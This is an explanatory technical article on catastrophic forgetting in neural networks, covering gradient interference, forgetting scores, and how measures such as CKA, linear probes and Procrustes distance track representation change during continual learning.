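# Catastrophic forgetting and how neural network representations change during continual learning

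## What does it mean for a neural network to forget?

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp drop in a neural network's performance on earlier tasks caused by training on a new one. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs, and then trains only on cars and trucks, may soon sort cats and dogs no better than chance. This is a problem for continual learning, in which one model trains on a sequence of tasks or data distributions with limited or no access to the earlier data. People learn this way all their lives, but neural networks mostly cannot, as *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains. The failure is expensive. When useful new data arrive after a long training run, training on them alone does not work, so companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data, old and new.

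Performance measures only a network's answers, so a drop in performance doesn't show whether the network has lost the knowledge behind those answers or kept it in a form that its final layer can no longer use.

### The first demonstrations

Researchers in the 1980s expected only a little interference between old and new learning. Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how McCloskey and Cohen tested this in 1989 by training a small network on school arithmetic. The network first learned the 17 "ones" sums, 1+1 through 9+1 and 1+2 through 1+9, until it got all of them right. Then it trained on the 17 "twos" sums. Within the first five trials on the twos, its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five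 more trials it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of the ones right.

This forgetting was called "catastrophic" by comparison with human forgetting. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had volunteers memorize pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives ("dax" with "regal"), then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen simulated the experiment with a neural network, it forgot the first list abruptly. *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (Ratcliff, 1990) found that networks that had to recognize previously studied items also rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. The networks' ability to tell studied items from unstudied ones did not improve steadily with learning, and sometimes got worse.

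These studies counted an item as forgotten when the network's output missed its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg soon borrowed another test from Ebbinghaus's work on human memory: they measured how long the network needed to relearn the old material. Often a network that had failed completely on the old items relearned them very quickly, so some of the old learning must have survived. French adds that later work found cases of forgetting that were not shallow in this way. Researchers have therefore suspected that "forgetting" covers more than one thing for nearly as long as they have known about the phenomenon, which persisted in the deep networks of the 2010s and now in large language models.

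### Why a step for the new task disturbs the old one

A network stores what it learns in its weights, the adjustable numbers that multiply signals passing between layers. Training computes a loss, which measures the error on the current data, and then the loss's gradient, the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest. It changes the weights slightly in the opposite direction and repeats. When a network that has learned task A trains on task B, this calculation doesn't include the error on task A.

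The gradients of the losses on tasks A and B are $g_A$ and $g_B$. A step of size $\eta$ for task B changes the weights by $-\eta g_B$, which changes task A's loss by approximately $-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$. If the gradients point in similar directions, the dot product is positive and the step lowers both losses. If they point in opposing directions, A's loss goes up, which is how *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) defines interference. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer and colleagues (2018) conclude that a network should share weights between examples whose gradients align and use separate weights for examples whose gradients conflict.

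When the network has just finished learning task A, its weights sit near a minimum of A's loss, so $g_A$ is close to zero and the first-order term vanishes. The remaining term, in $\eta^2$, depends on how sharply A's loss curves along the step, and it cannot be negative at a minimum. The first steps of training on task B therefore raise A's loss slightly or not at all. As training moves the weights further away, A's gradient stops being zero, and steps that reduce B's loss often increase A's, with no data from A to correct them. French reports that the loss landscape can also contain "weight cliffs", where even a small weight change destroys earlier learning.

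Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. A gradient step on one new input $x_B$ changes $W$ by $-\eta\,\delta\,x_B^\top$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the error signal at the layer's output. The layer's response to an old input $x_A$ then changes by $-\eta\,\delta\,(x_B \cdot x_A)$. If $x_A = (1,1,0)$ and $x_B = (0,1,1)$, they share one active entry, so their dot product is 1, while $x_B \cdot x_B$ is 2. The old input's response therefore moves half as far as the new input's, in the same direction, even though the step was meant only for the new input. If the two inputs shared no active entries, the old input's response would not change. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) calls this shift (the accumulated weight change times the old input) interference activation, and shows that if it is zero at every layer, the outputs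 for the old task stay exactly the same.

Several early methods tried to eliminate the overlap between representations. French notes that sparse, barely overlapping codes generalize less well to new examples, because the shared weights that cause interference also let a network apply what it learned from one example to others. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network learns both tasks if their training examples are mixed together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting either.

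The same review sorts the remedies into six families. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into later training. Parameter regularization adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks, as in elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Functional regularization penalizes changes in what the network computes on a chosen set of inputs, and learning without forgetting (LwF) uses the new task's inputs for this. Optimization-based methods change how the weights are updated, for instance by removing the part of an update that would hurt an old task. Context-dependent processing uses only certain parts of the network for each task. Template-based classification learns a template for every class and assigns an input to the class whose template fits best.

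### Representation, readout and feature

Describing what a network has lost requires separating its representations from its readout. When the network processes an input, each layer produces a vector of activations, which is the input's representation at that layer. The readout is the computation that turns a representation into an output. It is usually the last linear layer, also called the head, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer. The network outputs the answer with the largest sum.

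A feature is a pattern in the input that a layer encodes, such as a curved edge or the color yellow. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, adopt the common working assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The representation of an input $x$ is then a sum,

$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i ,$$

in which $\phi_i$ is the vector for feature $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is a number for how strongly the pattern is present in $x$. A photograph of a lemon would have a large coefficient on the "yellow" vector and a small one on the "wheel" vector. Later layers recover a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with a readout vector of their own, $r_i \cdot a(x) \approx f_i(x)$. This works perfectly only if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and often it is not, since networks tend to encode more features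 than they have dimensions (superposition).

A network can fail at an old task even though its representations still contain the information needed to perform it. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example, a network with a separate head for each task. If we shuffle the order of the activations that feed the heads, in the same way for every input, each head applies its weights to the wrong activations. By the usual measure, the drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, the network has forgotten everything, but the activations still contain all the same information.

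### What the network has to answer, and how to score it

How much a network appears to forget depends on what the test asks of it. Researchers often make a task sequence by cutting up MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into five pairs: first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, separate the possible tests by what the network knows about the task. In task-incremental learning the network learns which task it faces, so given an image from the last pair it only has to choose between 8 and 9. In class-incremental learning it gets no such hint and has to choose among all ten digits. (Their third scenario, domain-incremental learning, keeps the question the same, say "odd or even?", while the kind of input changes.)

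In the task-incremental setting, each task can have its own output head. Later tasks don't train that head, but they keep changing the shared layers beneath it, so the head can become outdated even when the representation is still sound. In class-incremental learning, the network also has to distinguish classes from different tasks, such as a 0 and an 8, without ever having trained on them together. Poor performance may therefore partly reflect a boundary the network never learned, rather than one it lost.

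The usual forgetting score comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. Let $a_{l,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after the network has trained on tasks 1 to $l$. After task $k$, the forgetting of an earlier task $j$ is its best past accuracy minus its present one,

$$f_j = \max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j},$$

and the score for the whole network is the average of $f_j$ over the $k-1$ earlier tasks. Suppose accuracy on task 1 is 70% when the network first learns it, rises to 80% after task 2, then falls to 60% and 50% after tasks 3 and 4. Forgetting is 30 points. An older measure, which compares the end with the first figure only, would give 20 and miss the fact that task 2 had helped.

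A low forgetting score does not by itself mean that a network is good at continual learning, because a network whose weights never change after the first task forgets nothing but also learns nothing new. Chaudhry and colleagues call this failure to learn intransigence and measure it separately. Average accuracy does not distinguish forgetting from intransigence, since 0% on the old task and 100% on the new one gives the same average as the reverse.

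### Three ways to lose a label

All these scores count right answers, but a network can stop giving right answers for different reasons. For example, a layer might have only two activations, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The first stores a label, which is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The second stores something unrelated to the label, such as the brightness of the picture. The readout answers using only the sign of $z_1$. It makes a mistake only if the noise reaches five standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about once in 3.5 million inputs, so accuracy is practically 100%. The network then trains on another task, and one of three things happens to the representation.

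In case A, later training rotates the space by 90 degrees. Now $z_2$ encodes the label, and $z_1$ encodes the brightness with its sign reversed. The old readout still uses $z_1$, so its accuracy falls to chance, 50%. But a new readout that uses $z_2$ is as accurate as the original was before the rotation.

In case B, later training sets $z_1$ to zero for every input, and the old readout again scores 50%. Here, neither refitting the readout nor using a more elaborate decoder would help, because only brightness is left in the layer. The label may still be present in earlier layers, and the network could learn to pass it to this layer again.

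In case C, the label's contribution to $z_1$ shrinks from $\pm 1$ to $\pm 0.1$ while the noise stays at 0.2. The signal is now half the noise's standard deviation, and the old readout is right about 69% of the time. Multiplying $z_1$ by ten doesn't help, because it multiplies the noise by ten as well, and the best possible readout stays at 69%. If the noise had shrunk in proportion to the signal, there would have been no loss. In a real network, much of this "noise" would be other features whose directions overlap with the label's. Masip and colleagues make the corresponding point that a feature's fading reduces how cleanly a layer encodes it only when it overlaps with other features.

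Output forgetting is the drop in old-task performance measured with the model's own readout. Representation forgetting is the drop that remains after refitting the best linear readout on the current representation.

| Case | Change to the representation | Old readout | Refitted readout | Output forgetting | Representation forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rotated by 90 degrees | 50% | 100% | 50 points | 0 points |
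| B | First coordinate set to zero | 50% | 50% | 50 points | 50 points |
| C | Label shrunk to a tenth, same noise | 69% | 69% | 31 points | 31 points |

Cases A and B have the same standard forgetting score but need different repairs. After the rotation, a handful of labeled examples would be enough to fit a new readout, whereas after the erasure, the layers below would have to learn to encode the label again. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models, that accuracy at a single point in training cannot show whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden. Distinguishing the two requires measuring the representation itself.

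## How is change inside a network measured?

To measure how a representation changes, researchers run a fixed set of inputs, usually test examples from the old task, through two saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, one from before training on the new task and one from after. Recording the activations at a chosen layer gives one table per checkpoint, with a row for each input and a column for each activation. Let $X$ be the earlier table and $Y$ the later one. Each measure below is designed to be insensitive to certain kinds of change, but it also unintentionally fails to detect others.

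The two-activation layer from the opening section is a good test because we know exactly what the network lost. We also assume that brightness has mean zero and the same variance as $z_1$, which is 1.04 (1 from the label and 0.04 from the noise). Each input keeps the same noise from one checkpoint to the next, and the readout gives the two possible answers scores of $z_1$ and $-z_1$.

### Comparing activations directly

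The simplest approach compares each input's activation vector $x$ at the earlier checkpoint with its vector $y$ at the later one. Cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},$$

is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. Researchers can also take one activation at a time and correlate its values before and after, across all inputs. Correlation ignores a shift in that activation's average or a change in its scale. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, define a stricter distance, the largest $\|x-y\|$ over all the old task's inputs, which is zero only if nothing has moved.

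All of these assume that activation number 12 has the same role in both tables. Separately trained networks have no such correspondence, and although two checkpoints of the same network start out with one, training can move a feature to other activations. In case A, the rotation, every input's new vector is at right angles to its old one, so the cosine is always 0 even though the layer has lost no information. Kim and colleagues avoid relying on raw drift because internal features can change and still produce the same output.

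### Centered kernel alignment

CKA avoids matching activations by comparing pairs of inputs instead. If two photographs of dogs had similar vectors before the new training, CKA registers whether they still do. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, start from the dot products between all pairs of inputs, which form the tables $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. Multiplying these tables entry by entry and adding up the results gives the same number as $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of a usually much smaller matrix. Dividing by the size of each representation gives linear CKA:

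$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The formula assumes that each column of $X$ and $Y$ has mean zero. The score is 0 if no activation in one table correlates with any activation in the other, and 1 if the dot products match up to a constant factor. Rotating the space doesn't change any dot product, so CKA is exactly 1 in case A. Shuffling the activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the score either.

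Stretching some directions more than others lowers CKA, though *POUR* (2025) proves that a mild stretch barely changes it. Kornblith and colleagues chose this sensitivity deliberately. A measure that ignored every invertible linear map would give the same score to any two full-rank representations with at least as many activations as inputs, because some linear map turns each into the other. They also argue that scale carries information, since networks that start from different random weights develop similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most).

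Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, brought CKA into the study of forgetting by comparing each layer before and after training on a second task. They also ran experiments in which they froze or reset layers. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* argues that CKA cannot distinguish damage from improvement. A layer that gets better at the old task during later training still moves away from its earlier state, which lowers its CKA.

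### The old readout and a refitted probe

A linear probe measures the old task's performance directly. At each checkpoint, researchers freeze the network, fit a new linear classifier to the layer's activations using the old task's training data, and test it on held-out examples. If $W_{\text{old}}$ is the network's own readout from the earlier checkpoint, $W_X$ and $W_Y$ are the best linear classifiers for the two checkpoints, and $\mathrm{acc}$ is test accuracy, then

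$$\text{output forgetting} = \mathrm{acc}(W_{\text{old}}, X) - \mathrm{acc}(W_{\text{old}}, Y),$$

$$\text{representation forgetting} = \mathrm{acc}(W_X, X) - \mathrm{acc}(W_Y, Y).$$

The remaining gap at the later checkpoint, $\mathrm{acc}(W_Y, Y) - \mathrm{acc}(W_{\text{old}}, Y)$, is the accuracy that a new readout could recover.

Probes need labeled data from the old task, which a continual learner may no longer have, so they are better suited to diagnosis than to repair. They also need more examples than the layer has activations. Otherwise a linear classifier can usually fit even random labels, and only the held-out accuracy is informative. A probe misses whatever a linear classifier can't extract, such as a class whose examples form a ring around another class. It also ignores scale, so it can detect a feature that has become too faint for the later layers to respond to. A successful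 probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

### Mapping the later representation back to the earlier one

If training has only re-encoded the old representation, some matrix $T$ should turn $Y$ back into $X$. Kornblith and colleagues include this comparison among the alternatives to CKA. It gives the share of the earlier representation's variance that a linear map can reconstruct from the later one:

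$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_T \|X - YT\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}.$$

Kim and colleagues use the worst input instead of the average. If $h_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $h_{\text{new}}(x)$ are an input's activation vectors at the two checkpoints, their representation discrepancy is

$$D = \min_T \max_x \|h_{\text{old}}(x) - T\,h_{\text{new}}(x)\|,$$

where $x$ ranges over the old task's inputs. If $D$ is small, then $h_{\text{old}}(x) \approx T\,h_{\text{new}}(x)$ for all of them. Any linear readout $C$ that worked on the old activations then gives $C\,h_{\text{old}}(x) \approx (CT)\,h_{\text{new}}(x)$, and $CT$ is itself a linear readout. A refitted probe can therefore do about as well as the original one.

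A large $D$ does not mean that the network has forgotten the task. If training had erased brightness in case B but kept the label, $D$ would be large, yet the network could still do the task as well as before. A single odd image can also determine $D$, because $D$ depends on the worst input. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, though, $D$ rose almost linearly with representation forgetting. Kim and colleagues introduced $D$ mainly because they could derive bounds on it, which they couldn't easily do for the accuracy of a refitted classifier.

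Neither $R^2$ nor $D$ needs labels, but an unrestricted map has the same weakness as a probe: with as many activations as inputs, it can usually fit anything. Allowing only rotations and reflections avoids this, and gives the orthogonal Procrustes distance,

$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \|X - YR\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|Y^\top X\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. If we first scale each table to have norm 1, the distance runs from 0 to 2.

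### Finer measures of the output

Accuracy stops being informative once it reaches zero, which often happens within a few epochs of a new task. Anwar, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *The Gentle Collapse*, propose six measures based on the network's softmax output, the probabilities it assigns to each of $C$ classes. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In their example, two networks misclassify an image of class 0. The first assigns classes 0 to 3 probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01, and the second assigns 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15. Accuracy is zero for both networks, but their scores on the measures differ. In the formulas, $p$ is the true class's probability, $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability, and $r$ is the true class's rank (1 is the top).

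| Measure | Score for one input | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-label rank | $1 - (r-1)/(C-1)$ | 0.67 | 0 |
| Log true-label rank | $1 - \ln r / \ln C$ | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reciprocal true-label rank | $(C-r)/((C-1)\,r)$ | 0.33 | 0 |
| Confusion margin | $1 + p - p_{\max}$ | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| True-label confidence | $p$ | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Normalized KL | $1 - \min(-\ln p,\ \ln C)/\ln C$ | 0.47 | 0 |

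Anwar and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, as five tasks of 20 classes with some replay. They found 31 cases of 0% accuracy on a class. In the middle half of these cases, the confusion margin ranged from 0.32 to 0.50 and true-label rank from 0.60 to 0.76. True-label confidence and normalized KL were almost always close to zero, so they added little information beyond accuracy.

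The median true-label rank in those cases was 0.65, which puts the right class about 36th out of 100 in the median case. A random ordering would score about 0.5, so this is a real but modest sign of leftover knowledge. The confusion margin is harder to interpret because a network that gives every class the same probability gets the best possible score, 1, even though its output contains no information about the image.

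The measures were also useful for choosing which old examples to replay. When Anwar and colleagues prioritized classes by the trend in their scores over the last three epochs, final accuracy was 41.1% using log true-label rank and 34.8% using accuracy, compared with 36.3% for uniform replay. Using the ordinary training loss also gave 41.1%. These results support their explanation that short trends are too noisy to estimate from a score that changes in jumps, but they don't show that the new measures are better than the loss.

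### The toy cases, scored

The table below applies the measures to the three original cases and to a fourth, case D, in which the label and its noise both shrink to a tenth of their original size. As the opening section noted, this change destroys nothing. The cosine treats each table as one long vector, the Procrustes distance uses tables scaled to norm 1, and the values assume an unlimited number of inputs.

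| Measure | A: rotated | B: label deleted | C: label shrunk, same noise | D: label and noise shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old readout | 50% | 50% | 69% | 100% |
| Refitted probe | 100% | 50% | 69% | 100% |
| Cosine | 0 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Linear map back, $R^2$ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| True-label confidence (0.87 before) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

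The old readout and the refitted probe together distinguish all four cases. Cosine gives its worst score to the harmless rotation. CKA scores the rotation correctly, but its scores for total loss (B), partial loss (C) and no loss (D) are practically the same. The Procrustes distance is slightly greater for D than for C, although of the two only C is harmful. The linear map distinguishes harmless changes from harmful ones, but its score of 0.50 in case B averages perfect recovery of brightness with no recovery of the label.

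True-label confidence depends only on the network's own answers, so it can't distinguish A from B. In case B the two answers tie exactly, and the rank measures and the confusion margin all give a perfect score of 1, because their formulas penalize the true class only when another class scores higher. Exact ties are rare in real networks, but near-ties raise the margin in the same way.

These figures also depend on how much the irrelevant feature varies. If brightness had ten times the variance of the label, deleting the label would leave CKA at 0.995 and $R^2$ at 0.91, but the refitted probe would still perform at chance.

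### Where CKA goes wrong

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same insensitivity in BERT, a language model. They deleted the principal components of its last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest, and used a probe to test how well the layer still encoded whether a movie review was positive. Their baseline for each measure was the difference between copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. The CKA difference exceeded its baseline only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. The Procrustes distance exceeded its baseline at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%.

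CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, consider what happens when a share $\rho$ of the inputs, the subset $S$, stays in place and all the other inputs move a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the altered representation approaches

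$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}[\|x\|^2]}\cdot\sqrt{d},$$

where $d$ is the effective number of dimensions that the representation occupies. The direction doesn't appear in the formula. A later layer whose weights are at right angles to that direction would not respond to the shift at all, however far CKA fell. The same limit applies when just one input moves. The factor $\rho/(1-\rho)$ is then roughly one divided by the number of inputs, so a single outlier can in principle drive CKA close to zero.

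To test this, Davari and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions, separated by a flat boundary, and moved one cube away from the other. CKA quickly fell below 0.2 (its calculated limit is about 0.11). They then took the last-hidden-layer representations from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and shifted those of one class without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA dropped to nearly 0, yet a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of one image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA substantially, though they had to move it very far.

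They then retrained a network to change the CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. The original network was 85.9% accurate, and versions retrained to maximize or minimize linear CKA between all layers were 85.5% and 85.4% accurate, respectively. They also made the grid of CKA scores between layers form a picture of a goblin or a Christmas tree, and accuracy stayed above 85%. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly reports that lowering the CKA between language models through training hardly changed their predictions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that networks computing the same function can have a linear CKA that tends to zero.

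Davari and colleagues say that they don't mean to discredit CKA, and that many applications may never produce these shifts. But some shifts do occur naturally. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced a pattern of high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs. Training on a new task could plausibly push one old class away from the rest in the same way, so a drop in CKA afterward is weak evidence of forgetting unless it is paired with a probe.

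High CKA scores can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a trained network and those of a network with random weights, although the two networks' filters looked nothing alike and the trained layers were more useful to a probe. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) compares CKA with the histories of individual features in an image model and finds that CKA captures the general trend but not the varied ways features develop.

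### Chance similarity and how to correct for it

CKA has a further problem when the layer has many activations and the test set has few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for the score that two completely unrelated random tables receive. If both have $P$ columns and $N$ rows, it simplifies to

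$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{P}{P+N+1}.$$

The similarity score of two unrelated layers depends on their width and on the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers of 1,000 activations score about 0.5, and two layers of 10,000 activations score about 0.91. With 100,000 inputs, the 1,000-activation layers score about 0.01. This is the biggest problem when researchers compare forgetting across layers of different widths, because a wide layer's higher chance score can make it appear more stable than a narrow one.

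Murphy and colleagues recommend debiased CKA, which replaces each term in the formula with an estimate that averages zero for unrelated data. When they compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with random tables of up to 250,000 columns, ordinary CKA rose toward 1 as the number of columns grew, while debiased CKA stayed near zero. They also compared image networks with brain recordings. Shuffling which recording belonged to which image barely changed ordinary CKA, but debiased CKA dropped to zero.

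Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each input is paired with some other input's activations, and recompute the score 200 times. The value $\tau$ that only 5% of the scores exceed becomes the new zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

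For example, a raw score of 0.71 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.42. Applying this correction weakened some of the evidence for a well-known claim that language models and image models represent the world more similarly as they improve. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on how many of each input's ten nearest neighbors the two representations share. That measure's chance score depends on the number of neighbors and inputs, not on width, and is only about 1% with 1,024 inputs.

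Neither correction helps when a change moves CKA without affecting the task, or affects the task without moving CKA. The toy scores of 0.71, 0.72 and 0.71 assumed unlimited inputs, so there was no chance similarity to remove. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) targets this mismatch between CKA and the task with a newer measure, which compares representations through "latent functional maps". The paper finds that the measure's score drops at first and then stays at about 0.78 under growing shifts that keep the classes linearly separable, while CKA keeps falling. This makes the measure better suited than CKA to judging whether a task survives, but less useful for measuring how far a representation has moved.

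Davari and colleagues advise using several measures at once. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) did this for image classifiers, and three other measures largely agreed with CKA. But agreement between measures doesn't guarantee that they track behavior. The global measures rated representations as more similar on images where the models' predictions differed than on images where they matched.

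Ding and colleagues propose judging each measure by how well it tracks something the network can do. They compute how far many representations are from a reference, then test whether those farther away also differ more from it in probe accuracy. The Procrustes distance did consistently well, while CKA did worse when the differences came from deleted components. They also tested whether the measures could predict how well whole models handled data unlike their training data, and on one set of models none did better than chance.

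## Which layers change, and which new tasks do the most damage?

Researchers can apply CKA and probes to one layer at a time to look for where in a network forgetting happens. Ramasesh and colleagues did this for image classifiers in 2020 and concluded that forgetting comes mainly from the higher layers, those nearest the output, and that a new task does the most damage when it is moderately similar to the old one. Later researchers have found networks whose lower layers forget more, and models in which the least similar task does the most damage.

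### Three tests on image classifiers

Ramasesh and colleagues used two kinds of task sequence. In split CIFAR-10, a network first learned to tell apart airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and then dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks, with a separate head for each task. In the other sequence, made from CIFAR-100, both tasks used the same broad categories, such as "fruits and vegetables" and "vehicles", but different kinds of objects within them. The network trained first on apples and bicycles, then on oranges and motorcycles. It had a single head and wasn't told which task an image came from. They tested VGG, a plain stack of layers, as well as ResNet and DenseNet, which have extra connections that let signals skip layers.

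They measured how much each block of layers changed by computing the CKA between its activations before and after training on task 2. The higher blocks changed a lot, while the lower blocks barely changed. Low CKA alone doesn't prove that a change hurt accuracy, so they added two tests based on accuracy.

In the freezing test, the lowest blocks stayed fixed while the network trained on task 2. This had little effect on its accuracy on task 2, so the features those blocks learned on task 1 were good enough for both tasks. But the test measured accuracy only on task 2, so it doesn't show whether changes to the lowest blocks harm task 1 when they aren't frozen.

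The reset test is more direct. After task 2, they reset some blocks to their weights from the end of task 1 and measured accuracy on task 1. Resetting the highest blocks raised this accuracy considerably, while resetting the lowest blocks helped much less. In a variant, they kept the lower blocks' weights from the end of task 2 and retrained only the top few blocks on task 1, which nearly restored the original accuracy.

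They also fitted a linear classifier to the activations of all the blocks together. VGG's accuracy on task 1 had fallen from 80% to 59%, and the classifier brought it back to 79%. ResNet went from 77% to 59% and back to 76%, and DenseNet from 87% to 48% and back to 80%. The same procedure on untrained networks reached only 42% to 54%, so having many activations to fit does not by itself explain the recovery. After task 2, the classifier also gave less weight to the last blocks and more to the earlier ones, which is consistent with the reset test.

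### A model with frozen features

To explain how a new task disturbs old answers, Ramasesh and colleagues simplified the network. Because the lower layers changed so little, they treated everything below the last layer as fixed once task 1 ends. The output for an input $x$ is then

$$f(x) = \sum_\mu \theta_\mu\, g_\mu(x),$$

where the $g_\mu(x)$ are the frozen activations and the $\theta_\mu$ are the last layer's weights, which are all that task 2 can change. The rule from the opening section, that a step on a new input shifts an old response in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs, now applies to the last layer alone. Summed over the new task's training inputs $x'$, one gradient step changes the output for an old input $x$ by

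$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \Theta(x,x')\,L'(x'), \qquad \Theta(x,x') = \sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x').$$

Here $\Theta(x,x')$ is the overlap of the two representations, and $L'(x')$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which is large when the network is still badly wrong about $x'$. If $\vec\Theta(x)$ lists the overlaps of $x$ with every new input and $\vec L'$ lists the derivatives, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the bound

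$$|\Delta f(x)| \le \eta\,\|\vec\Theta(x)\|\,\|\vec L'\|.$$

Ramasesh and colleagues tested the case of zero overlap, where the old outputs should not change, in a small network that learned to tell cars from planes and then cats from horses. When they rotated the second task's representations to be at right angles to the first's, the network kept its old predictions even though the last layer's weights changed a great deal. So a network can remember an old task without stable weights, although in the same paper EWC and replay both worked mainly by keeping the higher layers stable.

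### Why intermediate similarity is the worst

The bound is the product of overlap and error, so forgetting is small if either is small. An unrelated task overlaps little with the old one, while a nearly identical task overlaps a lot but the network already makes few errors on it.

A minimal example shows the peak in between. Suppose task 1 has one example, with representation $g_A$ of length 1 and a target output of 1, and the last layer's weights equal $g_A$, so the answer is exactly right. Task 2 also has one example with a target of 1, and its representation $g_B$ has length 1 and overlap $c$ with $g_A$. The network's first answer to the new example is $c$, so it is off by $1-c$. Training until the answer is right adds $(1-c)\,g_B$ to the weights, and the old output moves from 1 to

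$$1 + c(1-c).$$

The disturbance is zero at $c=0$ and $c=1$ and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $c=\tfrac12$. If the new target were $-1$, the old output would change by $-c(1+c)$, and the damage would be greatest at $c=1$, where the same representation must produce opposite outputs. A similar new task therefore does little damage only if it also requires similar outputs.

This helps with a puzzle in Ramasesh and colleagues' own results. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish two animals, or two objects such as a ship and a truck, and then trained on another pair. It forgot less when the second pair was of the same kind as the first. In another experiment, the network first learned four classes at once (deer, dog, ship and truck) and then trained on cats and horses. This time, the similar classes suffered more: the network forgot more about deer and dogs than about ships and trucks.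 (In VGG, trucks were an exception and behaved like the animals.)

Their explanation is that the relevant similarity is between representations, which depend on what the network has learned to distinguish. Training a network only to separate ships from trucks doesn't teach it to represent animals differently from objects, so any new pair overlaps heavily with the old one. In the example above, a new pair of objects might have an overlap of 0.9 and a pair of animals 0.6, which gives disturbances of 0.09 and 0.24. The four-class network has learned to separate animals from objects, so new animals might have an overlap of 0.6 with its old animal classes but only 0.1 with its old object classes. The new animals would then disturb the similar old classes more (0.24) than the dissimilar ones (0.09).

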